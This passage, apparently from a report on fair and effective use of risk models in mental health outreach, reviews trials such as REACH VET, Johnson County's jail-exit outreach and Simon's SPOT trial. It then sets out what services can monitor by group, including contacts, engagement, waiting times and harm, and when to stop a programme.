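The original model's many misses also limit what the programme could achieve. If outreach had saved every flagged veteran who would have died in a given month, suicides would have fallen by only about 2%. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the model missed 82.4% of suicides among veterans involved with the criminal legal system, so suicides in that group would have fallen by about 18%. This makes it hard to credit the programme with broad trends. KTVU's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that the suicide rate fell among veterans enrolled in VA health care and rose among those who were not. The model can't score veterans outside the system, so they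 are excluded before the first stage.

Neither evaluation estimates effects by sex or race, although both adjust for sex. Women made up 7% of the flagged veterans in the 2021 study. An estimate for women alone would have an interval nearly four times as wide as the study's overall interval, about 6 points either side, so even a 5-point fall in attempts would be hard to tell from no effect.

Dent and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for further research, that the programme may work less well for men or for people who use more lethal methods. Patients who die by suicide are older and more often male than those who survive an attempt, so this would fit a fall in attempts without a fall in deaths. If the hypothesis is right, the original model gave men extra points for a programme that helped them less.

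### A randomised trial in Johnson County

Johnson County, whose model for people leaving jail missed more Black and Hispanic people than White people, tested its outreach with a randomised trial. Rodolfa and colleagues randomly assigned each eligible person once, either to a group that could receive the new outreach or to a control group that could use only the county's existing services. The trial took no existing help away from anyone, and the mental health centre's crisis team could contact only 100 people a month anyway.

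The researchers also wanted to know whom outreach helps most. They first guessed that people at the highest risk might need more than a phone call could offer. So each month they chose 40 of the 50 people with the highest scores, 40 at random from the middle fifth of scores, and 20 from the lowest two-fifths. The team did not know which tier a person came from. Staff phoned people and then visited them at home, until the pandemic forced them to send a letter instead of visiting.

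The table shows one-year results for the highest tier, comparing everyone selected for outreach with the equivalent people in the control group.

| Highest-risk tier | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any service of the mental health centre | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Entered one of its care programmes | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
| Was arrested in one of the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
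| Was booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

The effect on use of services is convincing. The falls in arrests and days in jail are promising but could be due to chance. The trial did not establish any change in the number of people booked into jail, which is the outcome the model predicts. In the two lower tiers, the effects on arrests and jail were small and went in both directions.

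The effect on services may be large because so few of these people were already in care. Of the 100 highest-risk people the model identified in January 2019, only ten had any contact with the centre in the following month. Unlike at the VA, most of the calls therefore went to people nobody else was about to call.

The paper reports 3,221 trial participants in its text, but the group sizes in its table add up to 1,523. The smaller number is almost certainly right. Enrolment ran from May 2019 to January 2020, and nine monthly lists of 100 people, with an equal number of controls, allow for at most 1,800 participants. The published standard errors also match the 508 people that the table gives for the highest tier. With the 1,009 given in the text, they would be about 30% smaller.

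Rodolfa and colleagues do not report effects by race, nor did they check whether the two arms were balanced on race or adjust for it. The trial was too small to estimate effects precisely in smaller groups. If 11% of the highest tier were Hispanic, as in the cohorts used to build the model, that would be about 56 people across both arms. The confidence interval around their increase in service use would extend about 20 percentage points either side, twice the size of the effect.

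The trial also does not show where a group might fall behind. The centre often couldn't tell whether a voicemail, door hanger or letter had reached anyone, and it did not reliably record referrals to other providers. If staff referred people from one group elsewhere more often, that group would seem less engaged than it was. The researchers planned to correct the list for racial gaps while preparing the system for regular use, so the trial does not test the corrected list.

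### Calls that narrowed a gap

Evidence of benefit by group is easier to find for attendance, because missed appointments are common. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments* compared the year before and the year after a clinic for adolescents and young adults began phoning its patients. The share of missed appointments fell from 31.4% to 27.8% for Black patients and from 28.0% to 26.0% for Hispanic patients. It fell from 26.1% to 22.1% for male patients and from 22.4% to 20.4% for female patients, which roughly halved the gap between them. The clinic did not use a model to choose whom to call, and it had no comparison group, so other changes that year may explain part of the fall.

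The fall in missed appointments among White patients was not statistically significant, but the calls may still have helped them. The White group may have been too small, or may have missed too few appointments to begin with, for a benefit to be detected. To show that the benefit differs between Black and White patients, an evaluator has to estimate the difference between the two effects, with its own confidence interval.

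Services can also use a model to decide whom to call. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* cites work by Tarabichi and colleagues in which phone calls to patients with high predicted risk reduced missed appointments and narrowed racial gaps, mostly because Black patients attended more. Services hope for this result when they flag more people from a badly served group. However, this evidence comes from outside mental health, in a setting where a reminder may be all that a patient needs.

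### When outreach does harm

A phone call to someone with suicidal thoughts has to do much more than a reminder does, and a well-meant offer can go wrong. The best evidence is a trial led by Gregory Simon of Kaiser Permanente Washington, *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). It included 18,882 outpatients in four US health systems who had reported suicidal thoughts on more than half of recent days on a routine questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned them to usual care or to one of two offers, both delivered mainly through online messages for up to a year.

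People in the care management group could receive regular risk assessments and help getting treatment. People in the skills training group could use a website that taught four techniques from dialectical behaviour therapy, including mindfulness and paced breathing, with encouraging messages from a coach. The full therapy, which involves individual and group sessions, reduces repeated self-harm among people who volunteer for it.

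| Within 18 months | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| People who harmed themselves | 162 | 172 | 206 |
| Estimated share | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Hazard ratio compared with usual care (97.5% interval) | – | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |

Care management made no detectable difference, and people offered skills training were more likely to harm themselves. The table's 3.1% for usual care comes from NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) and fits the number of events. The trial's abstract gives 3.27% for usual care, the same figure as for care management.

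The increase might reflect better recording if people who had been offered help were more likely to seek care after hurting themselves or to say it was intentional. To address this, the researchers also planned an analysis that counted only self-harm leading to hospital admission or death, which depends less on a person's choice to seek help. In that analysis, the hazard ratio for skills training was 1.34 (interval 0.94 to 1.91). The estimate did not shrink, so better recording is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but there were too few severe events to be sure. Psychiatric News (2022) quotes the researchers' view that the results count against these low-intensity programmes, not against identifying people at risk.

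Equal flagging can leave a group worse off if the outreach does harm. Suppose the invented service's calls raised the average risk of a crisis among the people called from 50% to 52%. The original list, with 120 people from B, would cause two or three extra crises in B, while the balanced list, with 200 people from B, would cause four. The correction would satisfy equal opportunity but cause more crises in B, and no fairness measure calculated from the model's scores would show this harm.

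A service should therefore establish that a contact helps, or at least does no harm, before it decides how to share contacts fairly. The skills training was an optional offer that people could ignore, and equal sensitivity seems the safest choice for that kind of outreach. While nobody knows whether a programme works, the fairest arrangement is a trial that includes enough people from every group to find out.

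Simon's trial only partly checked who was reached and helped. Simon and Shortreed's (2021) presentation of the results, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, shows that about three-quarters of participants were non-Hispanic White and two-thirds were women. Only 750 (4%) were Black, and at the overall rate about 22 of them would have harmed themselves, spread across three trial groups. Patients could not take part if they did not use online messaging or if their records showed that they needed an interpreter. The presentation tests whether the effects varied by clinic, diagnosis, past use of services and predicted risk, but not by sex, race or age, so it is unknown whether the harm fell more heavily on one of these groups.

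### Appointments after the call

An outreach call can lead to care only if that care is available. *Mental health care may not keep pace with needs of women veterans* (Schoenherr, 2026) describes a survey of 2,083 veterans who served after September 2001. The researchers deliberately recruited many women and members of racial and ethnic minorities. The women reported 51% to 61% more kinds of mental health, alcohol or drug problems than non-Hispanic White men, but they did not have correspondingly more appointments for them. Women's additional physical conditions generally did come with additional appointments.

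The article also reports that the number of mental health visits did not differ significantly between groups after the researchers accounted for the number of problems. That result alone could mean that veterans with equal need got equal care, but women's visits did not rise with their greater need, which is evidence of a shortfall. The survey cannot show why. Its lead author, Jordan Davis, suggests staff shortages, long waits and the difficulty of fitting visits into busy lives. About six in ten of the women reported sexual violence during their service, and Davis notes that people who suffered it may find it risky to trust a large institution again.

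The 2025 version of REACH VET added military sexual trauma to its inputs, which may put more women on the list. The change will do little for these women if they then wait months for an appointment or have to see a clinician they don't feel safe with. Before a service gives a group more places on its outreach list, it should check that clinics can see more people from that group. It should also compare appointments with need, for example using symptom scores, because two groups can have the same number of visits even when one is more unwell and needs more care.

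### What to monitor, and how often

Some stages give clear results quickly, while others rarely do. If the invented service's contact and take-up rates held for everyone it flagged, staff would reach 320 of 400 people in group A and 100 of 200 in group B from a single list. The 30-point gap would have an interval of about 22 to 38 points, so the service could act on it immediately. The gap in take-up, 40% of everyone flagged in A against 20% in B, would also be clear from one list.

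Benefit is far harder to measure than contact or engagement. In the example, outreach lowers the crisis rate among flagged people in B from 50% to 47.5%. Detecting that would take about 6,300 people from B who were called and another 6,300 who were not, which is more than 30 lists' worth. A local service can check who is contacted and who engages, but it has to rely on large trials to know whether engagement helps.

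| Measure, for each group | How often | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted and successful contacts | After every list | A gap whose interval excludes zero |
| Refusals, complaints and requests for no further contact | After every list | A higher rate in one group, or a rise in any group |
| People who start care, and who remain after three months | Every three months | A gap in the share of all flagged people |
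| Waiting time from the call to a first appointment | Every three months | A longer wait in one group |
| Self-harm and crises, compared with people not called | Every six months, adding up all the data | A limit that the service set before it started |
| Sensitivity, PPV and calibration | Every year | A gap that appears in people who received no outreach as well |

Automatic alarms on these measures need limits drawn from the service's own data, like the alarms on model performance described earlier.

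The comparison with people not called works best if they are chosen at random. A service with 600 places could call the 500 people with the highest scores, then fill the last 100 places at random from the next 200. The people at greatest risk would still get calls, and the 100 not drawn would form a fair comparison group. Their outcomes would also show how the model performs when nobody intervenes. This method measures only the effect near the cut-off, which may be smaller than the effect at the top, as it was in Johnson County. But that is the effect that matters when a service moves places between groups, because the people who gain and lose places are those near the cut-off.

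### When to stop

Services need a rule for when to stop contacting each person, as well as one for ending the programme. In Simon's trial, staff sent up to three rounds of invitations over about two months, then stopped. Johnson County took people off the list for a year after they had appeared on it in two months. At the VA, clinicians decide whether a veteran who is flagged again needs another call. A fixed limit is clearer, but staff should stop calling people who decline and try a different kind of contact with those they haven't reached. If three unanswered calls end the process for everyone, the service will give up most often on people whose phone numbers change or who work shifts. Simon similarly says in the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's account that staff need to know how patients are receiving the messages while the programme is running.

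The limit for harm across a whole programme has to be set in advance and applied to everyone assigned to outreach. In Simon's trial, an ethics board had ruled that interim safety checks could not include people who actively refused the offer. Those people turned out to have the lowest risk of self-harm, and nobody in the usual-care group could be excluded this way, because none of them had received an offer. The exclusion made both programmes look more dangerous than they were. At the last check, in 2019, the data crossed the safety limit. Adding the people who had refused brought the figure back below the limit, and the safety board let the trial finish enrolling. The final analysis found that skills training had increased self-harm. Simon and Shortreed now recommend including everyone from the start.

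A single service would probably never detect harm of that size. If it made the same online offer to 600 people, it would expect about 24 of them to harm themselves within 18 months, compared with 19 if it did nothing, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Even with more than 12,000 people in two groups, the increase was barely detectable. So a service should avoid inventing its own treatment for suicidal people, and should stop using any treatment as soon as a large trial finds that it causes harm, even if the service's own figures show none.

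Lack of benefit is easier to act on. The Johnson County trial showed with about 500 people that outreach brought more of them into care. If a comparison of that size finds no increase in engagement, a programme meant to work by bringing people into care has little chance of preventing crises, and the money for its places could be spent on something else. The same test applies within each group, but a group that does not respond should get a different form of contact before it loses its places.

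If the service finds that a form of contact harms only one group, it should stop that contact for the group at once and continue it for other groups only if there is solid evidence that they benefit. It also has to hand over people who are partway through the programme. In both arms of Simon's trial that offered help, people who started and left within three months had the highest rate of self-harm. Leaving early may have been a sign of worsening illness rather than its cause, but either way, people whose programme is cut short need a named clinician who will keep in touch after it closes.
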